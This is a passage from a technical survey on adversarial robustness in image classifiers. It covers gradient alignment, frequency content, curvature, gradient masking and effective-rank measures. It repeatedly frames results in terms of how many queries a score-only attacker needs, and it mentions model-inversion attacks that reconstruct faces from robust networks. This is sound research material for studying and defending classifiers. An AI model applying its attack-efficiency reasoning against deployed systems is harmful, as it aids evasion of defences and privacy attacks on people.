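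One test of the relation between robustness and alignment used two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The best possible boundary is 0.15 from each sphere, and theory predicts that robustness divided by alignment will also equal 0.15. The measured ratios ranged from 0.148 to 0.151 across standard training, adversarial training and training that directly rewarded alignment.

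Nobody knows the shortest change that would turn a given photograph into an image of another class, so researchers estimated it with generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. For datasets with two classes, they trained a generator to produce the change itself, with a penalty on its length. For datasets with more classes, they searched the outputs of a ready-made generator for the image of the other class closest to the original. On synthetic data where the true change was known, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true changes was about 0.87 to 0.89 for the trained generator and 0.66 for the search.

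| Dataset and training | Alignment (cosine) | L∞ budget at which PGD fools half the images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 0.075 | 0.171 |
| MNIST, rewarded for alignment | 0.592 | 0.325 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.181 | 0.554 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10, rewarded for alignment | 0.025 | 0.012 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 0.041 | 0.023 |

Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues found that adversarial training raised alignment on all six of their datasets, and that rewarding alignment raised robustness on all six. But on MNIST, the model rewarded for alignment was much less robust than the adversarially trained one, despite having three times the alignment. They suggest that adversarial training also improves robustness in other ways, for instance by making the network closer to linear around each image.

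The CIFAR-10 figures are very small. A cosine of 0.041 is an angle of nearly 88 degrees, and a random direction in 3,072 dimensions typically has a cosine of 0.018, positive or negative, with any given vector. Errors in the generated images may explain part of the shortfall. Even so, a gradient can look like the object to a person and still be almost perpendicular to the shortest route to another class.

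### Why training against perturbations removes the noise

Tsipras and colleagues explained that robust gradients align with human perception because adversarial training makes a network invariant to small pixel changes, which people also ignore, so the two come to rely on similar features. This makes the result plausible but does not identify which parts of the gradient disappear.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) gave a more exact account in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* They start from the common assumption that natural images lie on a thin curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. At each image, the directions that run along the surface, such as a small change of pose or lighting, make up the surface's tangent space. The other directions lead off the surface, into images that no camera would produce.

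Suppose that in the three-pixel classifier's natural images, the first and third pixels are always equal. The weights (2, −1, 2) and (10, −1, −6) then give every natural image the same score, because the weights on the equal pixels add up to 4 in both cases. Training on clean images therefore provides no reason to prefer either classifier. For the image (0.3, 0.6, 0.3), both scores are 0.6, but the gradients have lengths of 3 and 11.7, so the boundary distance is 0.2 for the first classifier and 0.05 for the second. The second gradient is longer because it has an extra component that makes the first and third pixels differ, which never happens in a natural image.

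An attacker with an L2 budget of ε can lower the margin by ε times the length of the gradient, so adversarial training favours weights that give a shorter gradient. Removing sensitivity to off-manifold directions shortens the gradient without reducing accuracy on clean images, because those images don't vary in these directions. Reducing sensitivity along the manifold raises the ordinary loss, because the network uses that sensitivity to tell cats from dogs. Training therefore cuts the off-manifold part of the gradient first, and what remains follows the ways in which natural images vary.

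The effect of adversarial training depends on the norm that limits the attacker. The weights (4, −1, 0) give every natural image the same score as (2, −1, 2), but almost half of their gradient's squared length lies off the manifold. An L∞ attacker gains no more against them than against (2, −1, 2), because the absolute values sum to 5 in both, so training with an L∞ budget would not remove this off-manifold sensitivity.

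Srinivas and colleagues proved the geometric part of this account. For very small random noise, the squared change in a network's output is proportional to the squared length of the gradient in the directions of the noise. The fraction of the response that comes from off-manifold noise therefore equals the fraction of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold. In the search-space notation above, this fraction is 1 − s, where s is the share of the gradient's squared length captured by the image's own tangent space.

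Srinivas and colleagues also proved that the ideal classifier, one that knows the exact probability of each class, has gradients that lie along the manifold and are nonzero only in the parts of the image that help predict the class. For a cat against a varied background unrelated to the label, the gradient is zero on the background. It remains a hypothesis that real robust networks behave the same way. Srinivas and colleagues supported it with the argument about training losses and with experiments, but acknowledged that they had no rigorous proof.

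### Alignment rises, then falls

The main experiment used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with several methods, each at many strengths. One method penalised the length of the gradient and another added noise during training. An autoencoder estimated the tangent space at each image. The experiment then measured how much the output changed when random noise of a fixed size was added, either along the tangent space or perpendicular to it.

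Networks with little or no robust training reacted more to off-manifold noise. With stronger training, this reaction shrank while the reaction to on-manifold noise stayed about the same, as the account predicts. Beyond a certain strength, the reaction to on-manifold noise also fell, and accuracy fell steeply with it.

To measure visual alignment, they compared each gradient with the score of the data distribution, which is the gradient of the log probability density of images and points towards more probable images. (This score is unrelated to the class scores a classifier returns.) They estimated it with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The estimate is the denoised image minus the noisy one, divided by the variance of the noise. They then rated the similarity between this estimate and the classifier's gradient using another network, whose ratings are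 known to match human judgments of visual similarity well.

Similarity rose with the strength of robust training, peaked at an intermediate strength and then declined. Networks near the peak were still accurate but had already lost much of their off-manifold sensitivity. On a 64 × 64 version of ImageNet, excessively robust networks also lost accuracy and gradient alignment.

Srinivas and colleagues partly acknowledge a weakness in this comparison. The score they used describes what makes an image of a given class probable, including details that other classes share, such as grass or sky. An ideal classifier's gradient would leave those details out. A high similarity therefore shows that the gradient looks like image content, but not that it picks out the content that matters for the decision.

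Results from current architectures fit this account. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) studied Swin Transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, on the full ImageNet. They correlated gradient size with edge strength at each pixel, both on a logarithmic scale. The correlation was −0.44 for the standard network, whose gradient was larger in flat regions, and +0.57 for the adversarially trained network. A third network, trained only on clean images with a penalty on the absolute size of its gradient, also reached +0.57. Alignment can therefore appear without adversarial examples if training discourages needless sensitivity.

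### Features that predict the label but break easily

The off-manifold account assumes that the lost sensitivity was useless. Tsipras and colleagues analysed an artificial task in which it was useful. One feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and many others are each only weakly related to it. With 10,000 weak features, each shifted by 0.04 towards the correct label and with noise of standard deviation 1, a classifier that averages them is right more than 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.08 can reverse every shift, and the classifier is then almost always wrong. Tsipras and colleagues proved that adversarial training instead yields a classifier that is right 95% of the time, even against much larger perturbations.

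In this task, the standard gradient is spread over thousands of features that each mean little, while the robust gradient falls on a feature that a person could point to. Robust training also lowers accuracy in this task, and the robust networks in these studies are usually less accurate on clean images. In real networks, robust training probably removes both sensitivity that never helped classification and some that did.

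The same task gives a reason not to infer too much about shared directions, because adversarial training changes the direction the classifiers share without making their gradients agree less. Standard classifiers trained on separate samples all average the same weak features, so an adversarial example for one fools the others. This kind of sharing might reduce the number of queries an attack needs. The robust classifiers all rely on the same strong feature, so their gradients agree just as well.

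### Training for alignment directly

In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) tested whether training a network to have aligned gradients makes it harder to fool, which should not happen if alignment is only a by-product of robustness. They trained networks on clean images only and added a second term to the loss. For each class, this term measured the cosine between the gradient of that class's score and a target gradient that a person would find meaningful, so it constrained the gradient's direction but not its length.

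Their simplest targets pointed from the current image towards an example of the class, the average of the class's training images, or the member of the class most similar to the current image. Their best target came from a diffusion model. By Bayes' rule, the gradient of the log probability of a class given the image equals the score for images of that class minus the score for images in general. The subtraction removes what images of the class share with all other images, which the comparison with the score had left in.

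The resulting models were attacked with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong white-box and black-box attacks that often exposes defences that only hide their gradients. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean images | AutoAttack, L2 budget 0.5 | AutoAttack, L∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Aligned to class averages | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
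| Aligned to diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

Strong attacks therefore confirmed the gain, though adversarial training did better against the kind of perturbation used in training. At an L2 budget of 1, however, twice the budget used to train the L2 network, the diffusion-aligned network kept 30.4% accuracy and the L2-trained one 18.8%. Alignment also did better on STL, a dataset with only 5,000 training images, where its accuracy under the L2 attack was 66.0%, compared with 46.3% for the better adversarially trained network. Adversarial training is known to do badly with so little data, so this comparison favors alignment.

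On ImageNet, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin Transformer to align its class gradients with image edges and nothing else. It reached 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack with an L∞ budget of 4/255, compared with zero for the standard network and 56.2% for the adversarially trained one. They took this as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness, but the results support a weaker claim. By one of their two measures, the edge-trained network's gradients followed edges more closely than the adversarially trained network's (0.61 against 0.56), yet it was far easier to fool. Alignment most likely helps because it rules out much of the useless sensitivity that brings the decision boundary close to the data. In a toy experiment by Ganz and colleagues on points in a plane, training for alignment moved the boundary visibly away from the data, which is consistent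 with this explanation.

### A harder generative test

Following the gradient from a real photograph makes it much easier to produce a realistic image, because the photograph already has realistic texture and shapes. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) removed this advantage in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* by starting from random pixels. They tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, and followed each network's gradient until the network assigned a chosen class a probability above 0.9.

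For nearly all networks and classes, the images generated from random pixels still looked like noise, including every class for one network with 43.2% accuracy under AutoAttack. A network with 60.0% accuracy produced a recognisable dog and horse, and one with 71.1% produced a horse, a dog and a deer. Robust gradients can add an object's features to a photograph much more easily than they can build the object from random pixels. This fits the off-manifold account, because random pixels lie far from any training image, and training near photographs does little to constrain the gradient there.

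Salvatore and colleagues also measured the dimensionality of the accepted images by the effective rank of their covariance. It was about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 for a standard network and about 250 for the most robust networks. This measure describes directions among images rather than gradients, and it depends heavily on how far each search moves. Each search starts from fresh noise and stops as soon as the network is confident. If the boundary is close, the noise hardly changes, so the accepted images have nearly as many dimensions as the noise. Consistent with this, they measured distances close to zero where the effective rank was highest.

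### Does a meaningful picture explain the decision?

A gradient can look sensible but reveal little about how the network decides. An edge detector, for example, produces a convincing outline of the object in a photograph without classifying anything. Srinivas and colleagues cite earlier findings that some popular methods for visualising a network's reasoning produce striking pictures that hardly depend on the network.

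The objection also has a mathematical version. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a proof by Srinivas and Fleuret that a standard classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily while its loss and accuracy stay the same. For example, adding the same function of the image to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax cancels the addition, but it can make the gradient of each separate score look like anything, such as a cat or a page of text. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* argues that robust classifiers resist such manipulation because their training depends on the gradient. This argument holds for off-manifold changes like the weights (10, −1, −6), but not for a function added to every score, because that leaves the adversarial loss unchanged too.

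This trick doesn't hinder an attacker, because the added function also cancels in the margin and in the gradient of the loss. It affects only pictures made from a single class's score.

Tests that change the input give better evidence that alignment reflects the decision. Srinivas and colleagues added a letter "A" to MNIST digits as a distractor, then put noise on either the digit or the letter. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and this difference was much larger in a robust network. The robust network's gradient therefore left out something visible that played no part in the decision, which an edge detector would not do. But in a dataset where the whole image helps to predict the class, even an ideal classifier's gradient may highlight everything and explain very little.

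Recent work often assumes alignment. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained ImageNet networks to guide realistic changes to an image, on the grounds that their gradients follow natural variation. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that the gradients of adversarially trained face-recognition networks trace the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face. These gradients help an attacker reconstruct a person's face from the model.

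### What alignment predicts about queries

Suppose robust training removes the off-manifold part of the gradient and leaves the rest unchanged, which is roughly what Srinivas and colleagues observed at moderate strengths. The boundary distance is then multiplied by 1/√s, where s is the share of a standard gradient's squared length inside the image's tangent space. If s is 2%, ρ/ε rises from about 0.1 to about 0.7, which gives the 49-fold increase in queries already calculated for a search of the full space.

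An attacker who could restrict her search to the tangent space would notice no difference, because the larger distance and the larger captured share cancel exactly in the formula (k/s)(ρ/ε)². Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the natural images of one ImageNet class vary in only about 20 dimensions. If she knew 20 such directions at her image, and they contained the whole robust gradient, she would need about 10 of those directions at ρ/ε = 0.7. No real attacker knows the tangent space that well, but alignment could still help one with a good generative model of images, even if gradients at different images have nothing in common.

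Most attackers use the same search directions for every image, so their query cost depends on how much the gradients of different images overlap. Alignment between gradients and images supports two opposite predictions about this overlap. If each gradient follows the edges of its own photograph, a photograph with a dog on the left and one with a dog on the right have gradients that hardly overlap. The gradient covariance then spreads over many directions, and its effective rank rises.

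But broad, smooth patterns account for most of the variation in natural images. The power at spatial frequency f falls roughly as 1/f². Salvatore and colleagues computed the effective rank of the images within a CIFAR-10 class from their covariance and found it was only about 10 out of 3,072. If robust gradients had the same steep spectrum, a few smooth patterns would capture much of every gradient, and the gradients' rank would fall.

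Which prediction is right depends on whether the gradient resembles an image or the spatial derivative of an image. Taking the derivative, as an edge detector does, multiplies the power at each frequency by f², which cancels the 1/f² decline in the image's spectrum. A gradient that resembles an image would therefore have a steep spectrum, and one that resembles a derivative would have a nearly flat one. Visual inspection can't distinguish the two, because both would follow the object. Edge correlations can't either, because they measure where the gradient is large but not its sign.

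The targets that Ganz and colleagues used show how little alignment constrains the rank. If every class gradient points from the image towards the average of that class, and all have the same scale, subtracting one from another cancels the image. The margin gradient is then the difference between two class averages, which is the same for every image, and with ten classes these differences span at most nine dimensions. If each class gradient instead points towards the member of that class most similar to the image, the difference changes from image to image. Under the L2 attack, the class-average network kept 47.3% accuracy and the nearest-member network 42.1%, so training towards shared directions gave similar robustness to training towards directions specific to each image.

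## Measurements of noise: frequency content and stability

Several groups have measured the spatial frequencies in robust gradients, which indicate whether a gradient resembles a photograph or only its edges. Their results also help clarify the common remark that robust gradients are less noisy, which does not distinguish between two properties. A gradient can be grainy, with values that jump from one pixel to the next, or unstable, changing a lot when the image changes slightly. The three-pixel gradient (2, −1, 2) is grainy but perfectly stable, because the classifier is linear. Graininess affects where an attacker should search, and instability affects how long her measurements stay useful.

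### Splitting a gradient into waves

Any image is a sum of waves, from uniform brightness at the lowest frequency to a pattern that alternates at every pixel at the highest. The same is true of a gradient plotted as an image. The Fourier transform computes how much of each wave is present, using sines and cosines. The discrete cosine transform uses only cosines. For a row of N values x₀ to x_N₋₁, its coefficient for frequency k is

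c_k = λ_k × the sum over n of xₙ cos( (2n + 1)kπ / 2N )

where λ_k is √(1/N) for k = 0 and √(2/N) otherwise. The gradient (2, −1, 2) has coefficients 1.73, 0 and 2.45. Their squares, 3, 0 and 6, add up to 9, the gradient's squared length, because the transform only rotates the coordinates. A third of the squared length is therefore at the lowest frequency and two thirds at the highest.

For images, the transform runs along the rows and then the columns. A band of frequencies is a subspace with its own captured share s. The band is the same for every image, so an attacker can search it without a reference model. Low-frequency bands are also small, since the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction makes up 1/64 of the dimensions.

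### Lower frequencies, depending on the dataset

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) ran PGD on every test image and averaged the Fourier spectra of the successful perturbations. The perturbations were spread evenly over all frequencies for a standard CIFAR-10 network, but were more concentrated at low frequencies for a robust one, with a spectrum like that of natural images. Since an edge map has a nearly flat spectrum, this suggests that a robust network's gradients resemble the image more than they resemble its edges.

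They also added one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 images, each with an L2 norm of 4, and recorded the error rate. The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The robust network made far fewer errors at high frequencies but slightly more at the very lowest. This test measures sensitivity to a fixed pattern, without searching for the worst perturbation, and it agrees with the PGD result.

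A PGD perturbation differs from the gradient because, under an L∞ budget, each step keeps only the gradient's signs. This turns smooth waves into square ones and moves some of their energy to higher frequencies. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, avoided this by taking the cosine transform of the gradient itself, computed at attacked images and averaged over the validation set. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training moved the gradients from high to low frequencies. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet (a smaller version with 64 × 64 images), the standard networks' gradients were already in the low to middle range, and adversarial training only concentrated them further. The idea that adversarial training shifts a network's sensitivity from high to low frequencies is therefore mostly a generalisation from CIFAR-10.

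Maiya and colleagues plotted these averages with the brightness evened out, so the plots show which frequencies are stronger but not by how much, and we can't calculate captured shares from them. They also used the gradient of the highest class score alone, which can contain parts that cancel in the margin.

Distances to the decision boundary don't have these problems. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) searched for the smallest L2 perturbation within a single frequency band that changes the label. On a linear margin this distance is ρ/√s, so a band with a short distance captures a large share of the gradient. For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the boundary was much closer along low frequencies than along high ones, which agrees with Maiya and colleagues. For a standard CIFAR-10 network,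 the distances were nearly the same in every band. When the researchers replaced the frequency bands with random subspaces of the same size, the differences between subspaces disappeared, as expected if each random subspace captures about k/d of the gradient.

Adversarial training increased the distances in every band, most at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, where the distances started out nearly equal, this means the gradient's share at high frequencies fell. The inference is weaker on ImageNet, because the high-frequency distances were already larger and could have grown by a larger amount without changing the shares.

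### Why the frequencies follow the data

Image size alone does not explain the difference between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, filtered PGD perturbations before adding them to images. The high-frequency part of a perturbation did more damage than the low-frequency part for a standard CIFAR-10 network, but the reverse was true for CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in a hundred classes.

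Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested the influence of the data by "flipping" the images. They took the cosine transform of each image, reversed the order of the frequencies in both directions and transformed back, so that low-frequency content became high-frequency and vice versa. Flipped images contain the same information but look like fine-grained noise to a person. Standard networks trained on flipped MNIST and flipped ImageNet had short distances to the decision boundary at high frequencies instead of low ones. On CIFAR-10, the effect of flipping was clear after adversarial training but hard to see in standard networks, because their distances hardly vary with frequency. The perturbations made during adversarial training stayed at high frequencies throughout on flipped CIFAR-10 and at low frequencies on the ordinary images. The researchers flipped the attacker's constraints too, so that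 the attacker could make the same changes to the underlying image in both cases.

Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, argues that this rules out the network architecture and the training algorithm as explanations, because only the data changed. The experiment does show that adversarial training has no built-in preference for low frequencies. But the flipped distances did not exactly mirror the originals, and the robust DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, kept 42.3% accuracy under attack on flipped CIFAR-10, compared with 54.9% on the ordinary images. The architecture probably still favours smooth patterns to some extent, although the researchers did not tune the training settings for flipped data.

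Another experiment suggests why adversarial training discards high frequencies on CIFAR-10. A standard DenseNet-121 classified 93.0% of ordinary test images correctly but only 27.5% once a filter had removed their high frequencies, so it relied heavily on them. The same architecture, trained from scratch on filtered images, classified 89.7% of the ordinary images correctly. Training without high frequencies therefore lowered accuracy by only about three percentage points, and discarding them removes a large part of the gradient that an attacker could use.

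Low-frequency gradients don't make a network robust by themselves. Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images that kept only the central 16 × 16 block of low frequencies. Its perturbations were more concentrated at low frequencies than a standard network's, but it was just as easy to fool:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean images | Images with only the lowest 8 × 8 frequencies | PGD, L∞ budget 8/255 |
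|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4% | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| Low-frequency images | 92.0% | 45.3% | 0.05% |
| Adversarial | 82.0% | 57.8% | 51.7% |

The network trained on low-frequency images has smooth gradients but still has a close boundary, so it separates the effect of frequency content from that of boundary distance. If its gradients lay entirely in the 16 × 16 band, an attacker would search 768 dimensions instead of 3,072 and need about a quarter as many queries as for a standard network with the same boundary distance.

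The robust network also did best when almost all the detail was missing, so it must use information in coarse shapes that the network trained on low-frequency images does not. The change begins in the first layer. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) measured the ratio of the first layer's average output to the variation around that average in a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. The ratio was 2.03 after standard training and 6.36 after adversarial training. This measure is crude because it treats everything except the average as high-frequency, even a broad, smooth gradient of brightness.

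### Curvature and linearity

The stability of a gradient depends on the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of pixel values. After a small move r, the gradient changes from g to about g + Hr. If H has an eigenvalue ν with direction u, moving a distance t along u changes the gradient by about νt, so the gradient is stable only if the eigenvalues are small.

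In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) measured these eigenvalues before and after adversarial training. They took standard ResNet-18 networks and trained them further on adversarial images, for 20 passes through CIFAR-10 and 10 through SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Many networks are piecewise linear, so the exact second derivatives of their scores are zero almost everywhere. They therefore compared gradients at points a finite distance apart, which picks up the bends that matter to an attack. Before the extra training, a few directions accounted for most of the curvature. After it, the eigenvalues, averaged over 100 test images, fell sharply on both datasets.

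Some of the loss's curvature comes from the softmax and the logarithm rather than from the network. In the three-pixel example, the margin has no curvature, but the Hessian of the loss has one nonzero eigenvalue, 0.65 × 0.35 × 9, or about 2.1. The corresponding eigenvector is parallel to the gradient, so moving along it changes the gradient's length but not its direction. In the CIFAR-10 network, adversarial training raised the cosine between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature from 0.43 to 0.90. This would be expected if the margin had become nearly linear, leaving mainly the curvature from the softmax and the logarithm.

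Attacks on the two networks gave a more practical measure of stability. With L∞ perturbations of at most 4 on the 0 to 255 scale, a single gradient step reduced the standard network's accuracy to 38.0%, and twenty PGD steps reduced it to 0.2%. The same attacks reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 61.0% and 56.9%, so for that network the gradient at the original image was nearly as useful as twenty gradients computed at successive steps.

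Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured how far the loss departs from a straight-line prediction anywhere within the perturbation budget:

γ(ε, x) = the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·g |

They trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 against PGD attacks with different numbers of steps. With one or two steps, γ was around 10, which is a very large error for a cross-entropy loss. With four or more, it was around 0.1. They compared only adversarially trained networks, so these results show that the strength of the training attack matters but don't measure how much a robust network differs from a standard one.

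Lower curvature also makes a network more robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on clean images with a penalty on curvature, and it kept 36.3% accuracy under twenty-step PGD with a budget of 8, compared with 0.0% for standard training and 43.7% for adversarial training. They also proved a bound that explains the gain. If the loss is quadratic around the image, has its largest eigenvalue ν > 0 and must rise by c to flip the label, then the distance to the boundary is at least

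(‖g‖/ν) ( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1 )

With c = 1 and a gradient of length 1, the straight-line estimate of the distance to the boundary is 1. A curvature of ν = 4 could reduce that distance to as little as 0.5, because the loss may steepen along the way. By this account, a classifier is easy to fool when its loss has a large gradient, even if the loss is linear, and upward curvature makes it easier. Goodfellow and colleagues had instead attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear.

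### What a smooth, steady gradient is worth to an attacker

Adversarial training therefore changes the gradient in two ways that should help an attacker who uses only scores, if the distance to the boundary stays the same.

Smoother gradients reduce the effective dimension k/s of a low-frequency search. The lowest 28 × 28 frequencies in the three colours of a 224 × 224 image make up k = 2,352 of its 150,528 dimensions. If this band captured s = 10% of a standard gradient and 50% of a robust one (both figures are invented), k/s would fall from 23,520 to 4,704, and a search of the band would need a fifth as many queries. On ImageNet the real gain may be modest, because standard gradients are already fairly smooth there. If the directions that standard models share are mainly low-frequency patterns, adversarial training should also increase this sharing. Testing this requires measuring the rank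 of the gradients, not just their spectrum, because gradients within the same 2,352 dimensions can still have nothing in common.

Steadiness makes each measurement more accurate. Expanding the margin f to second order, with H now its Hessian, shows what a finite difference with step h along a unit direction v actually measures:

( f(x + hv) − f(x) ) / h ≈ g·v + (h/2) v·Hv

The last term is an error due to curvature. Suppose a 3,072-dimensional margin has a gradient of length 1 and a single curved direction u, with an eigenvalue of 10. For a typical random direction and a step of 0.1, the error is less than 1% of the slope. But if the attacker probes along u, and the gradient has a cosine of 0.43 with u, she measures a slope of 0.93 instead of 0.43. Curvature therefore has little effect on random probes but can badly distort a probe along a direction chosen because it seemed promising. A two-sided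 difference cancels this error. With less curvature, she can use the one-sided version, which needs fewer queries, or take larger steps when the interface rounds its scores.

A steadier gradient also lets the attacker reuse old measurements. Suppose she estimates the gradient at one image and then moves to another, where the gradient has gained a perpendicular component τ times its original length. If this component is unrelated to the errors in her estimate, the estimate's squared cosine with the new gradient is lower by a factor of 1 + τ². A thousand old measurements are then as informative as 500 new ones at τ = 1, and as 100 at τ = 3. At τ = 0.1 they are as informative as 990, so she can keep moving in the same direction and use her queries on directions she has not yet probed.

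Taken alone, both changes should reduce the number of queries needed to attack robust models. If the number rises instead, something else must outweigh them, and greater boundary distance is the obvious candidate. In practice, the changes are hard to separate from distance because, under the bound on curvature, straightening the loss can itself move the boundary farther away.

### Gradient masking

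A network can also appear robust because its gradient is a poor guide for attacks, even though the decision boundary is still close to the input. Researchers call this gradient masking or gradient obfuscation. It can happen when the loss is so rugged that the local gradient does not reflect the overall trend, or so flat that the gradient almost vanishes.

To see the effect of ruggedness, suppose that a defence adds a fine ripple to the three-pixel classifier, so that the margin at distance t along the best direction is

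f(t) = 0.6 − 3t + 0.02 sin(1000t)

The boundary is still about 0.2 away, but the exact slope at t = 0 is −3 + 20 = 17, so a white-box attacker who follows the gradient moves in the wrong direction. An attacker who sees only scores does better here by using a finite difference. With a step of 0.1, it gives −3.1, close to the true trend of −3, because the step spans the ripples.

The loss can be flat simply because the scores are large. Multiplying the original three-pixel score by 1,000 gives a margin of 600, and the computed probability of cat rounds to exactly 1. The computed gradient of the loss is then zero, so PGD on the loss does not move, although the boundary is still 0.2 away. An attack on the raw scores works as before. For this reason, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that small gradients can give a false sense of robustness.

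Adversarial training can produce gradient masking if the training attack is too weak. The networks that Qin and colleagues trained with one or two PGD steps had extremely rugged losses, and such networks can withstand weak attacks but fail against strong ones. The Inception-v3 that Tramèr and colleagues trained on one-step examples also showed masking, because adding a random step before the attack's gradient step more than doubled the network's error rate.

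Qin and colleagues proved an inequality that helps to distinguish masking from real robustness. For any perturbation δ within the budget,

| L(x + δ) − L(x) | ≤ | δ·g | + γ(ε, x)

If both terms on the right are small, no permitted perturbation can raise the loss much, so the network is robust at that image. A small gradient does not guarantee this if γ is large. The researchers estimated γ with 50 steps of gradient-based search, which could also fail if the loss is rugged enough, so a small measured γ is good evidence but not proof.

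Stronger attacks provide a further check. Qin and colleagues compared a twenty-step attack with a much stronger one that tries every wrong class. Under the weaker attack, an adversarially trained wide ResNet kept 56.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a network trained with a penalty on non-linearity kept 54.2%. Under the stronger attack, the adversarially trained network fell to 48.8% and the other to 51.1%, which reversed their order. If accuracy keeps falling as the attack improves, the earlier figure was partly an artefact of the weaker attack, although the adversarially trained network kept most of its robustness after a drop of eight points. A black-box attack that succeeds where a white-box attack fails is also a warning sign, because knowing the weights should never put an attacker at a disadvantage.

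Gradient masking can distort query counts in either direction. A rippled margin may take few queries to attack with large probing steps and many with small ones, while a flat margin may take many only because the interface rounds its scores. In both cases, the number of queries reflects neither the boundary distance nor the directions that gradients share. Comparisons of standard and robust models are therefore most informative when the robust models have already withstood strong white-box attacks such as AutoAttack.

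## Measurements of rank: how many directions the gradients use

To find out whether a model's gradients share directions, we have to count the directions, because a frequency spectrum doesn't show this. Many papers describe the gradients or perturbations of ordinary models as "low-rank", but the term is used for several quantities, and a model can be low in one and high in another.

### Four quantities called rank

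The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its rows. The singular value decomposition expresses the matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, each with a singular value that measures its strength. A matrix with a few large singular values and many tiny ones is close to low-rank.

What this implies for an attack depends on the matrix. For an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes and images of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, the possibilities are:

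| Quantity | What it describes | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Grid rank | One colour channel of one gradient, laid out as a 224 × 224 grid | 224 |
| Jacobian rank | The gradients of all 1,000 class scores at one image | 1,000 |
| Covariance rank | The gradients at many images, one per image | 150,528 |
| Overlap between models | The share of one model's gradients that another model's leading directions capture | 1 |

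A low grid rank does not imply a low covariance rank. Suppose each image's gradient is nonzero at a single pixel value, whose position varies evenly across images. Each gradient has a grid rank of one in the channel that contains that value, but together the gradients span all 150,528 dimensions, and no direction is more common than any other. The covariance rank can also be low when the grid rank is high. A linear classifier whose weights are 1 along the diagonal of the image and 0 elsewhere has a grid rank of 224, but its gradient is the same at every image, so its covariance rank is one.

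Grid rank doesn't measure smoothness either. A checkerboard that alternates at every pixel has the highest possible frequency and a grid rank of one.

A low Jacobian rank at one image is equally uninformative about the gradients at other images. In the earlier example of a class that fills a ball, each point has only one gradient direction, but the gradients across the ball share no common direction.

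### Turning a spectrum into a count

To count directions across images, take the eigenvalues p₁, p₂, … of the gradient covariance, which add up to 1. Two common formulas turn them into an effective rank:

entropy effective rank = exp( − the sum over i of pᵢ ln pᵢ )

participation ratio = 1 / ( the sum over i of pᵢ² )

For the spectrum (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), both formulas give 4. For (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the entropy is 0.94, so the entropy effective rank is about 2.56. The squared shares add up to 0.52, so the participation ratio is about 1.92. The ordinary rank is 4 in both cases because it doesn't depend on how unequal the shares are.

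Estimating the participation ratio doesn't require building a matrix with 150,528 rows, because the sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the average squared cosine between the gradients at two independently chosen images. If that average is 0.001, the participation ratio is 1,000.

The two formulas can give very different values for a spectrum with one strong direction and a long tail. Suppose that one direction has a share of 0.1 and the other 150,527 divide the remaining 0.9 evenly. The participation ratio is then about 100, while the entropy effective rank is about 63,000. Either could be relevant to an attacker, depending on distance. At ρ/ε = 0.1, the attacker needs 1% of the gradient's squared length, which the strong direction alone supplies on average. At ρ/ε = 0.7, the attacker needs 49%, which takes about 65,000 directions. A published effective rank should therefore be accompanied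 by its formula, and preferably by the whole spectrum.

### Which of these saves queries

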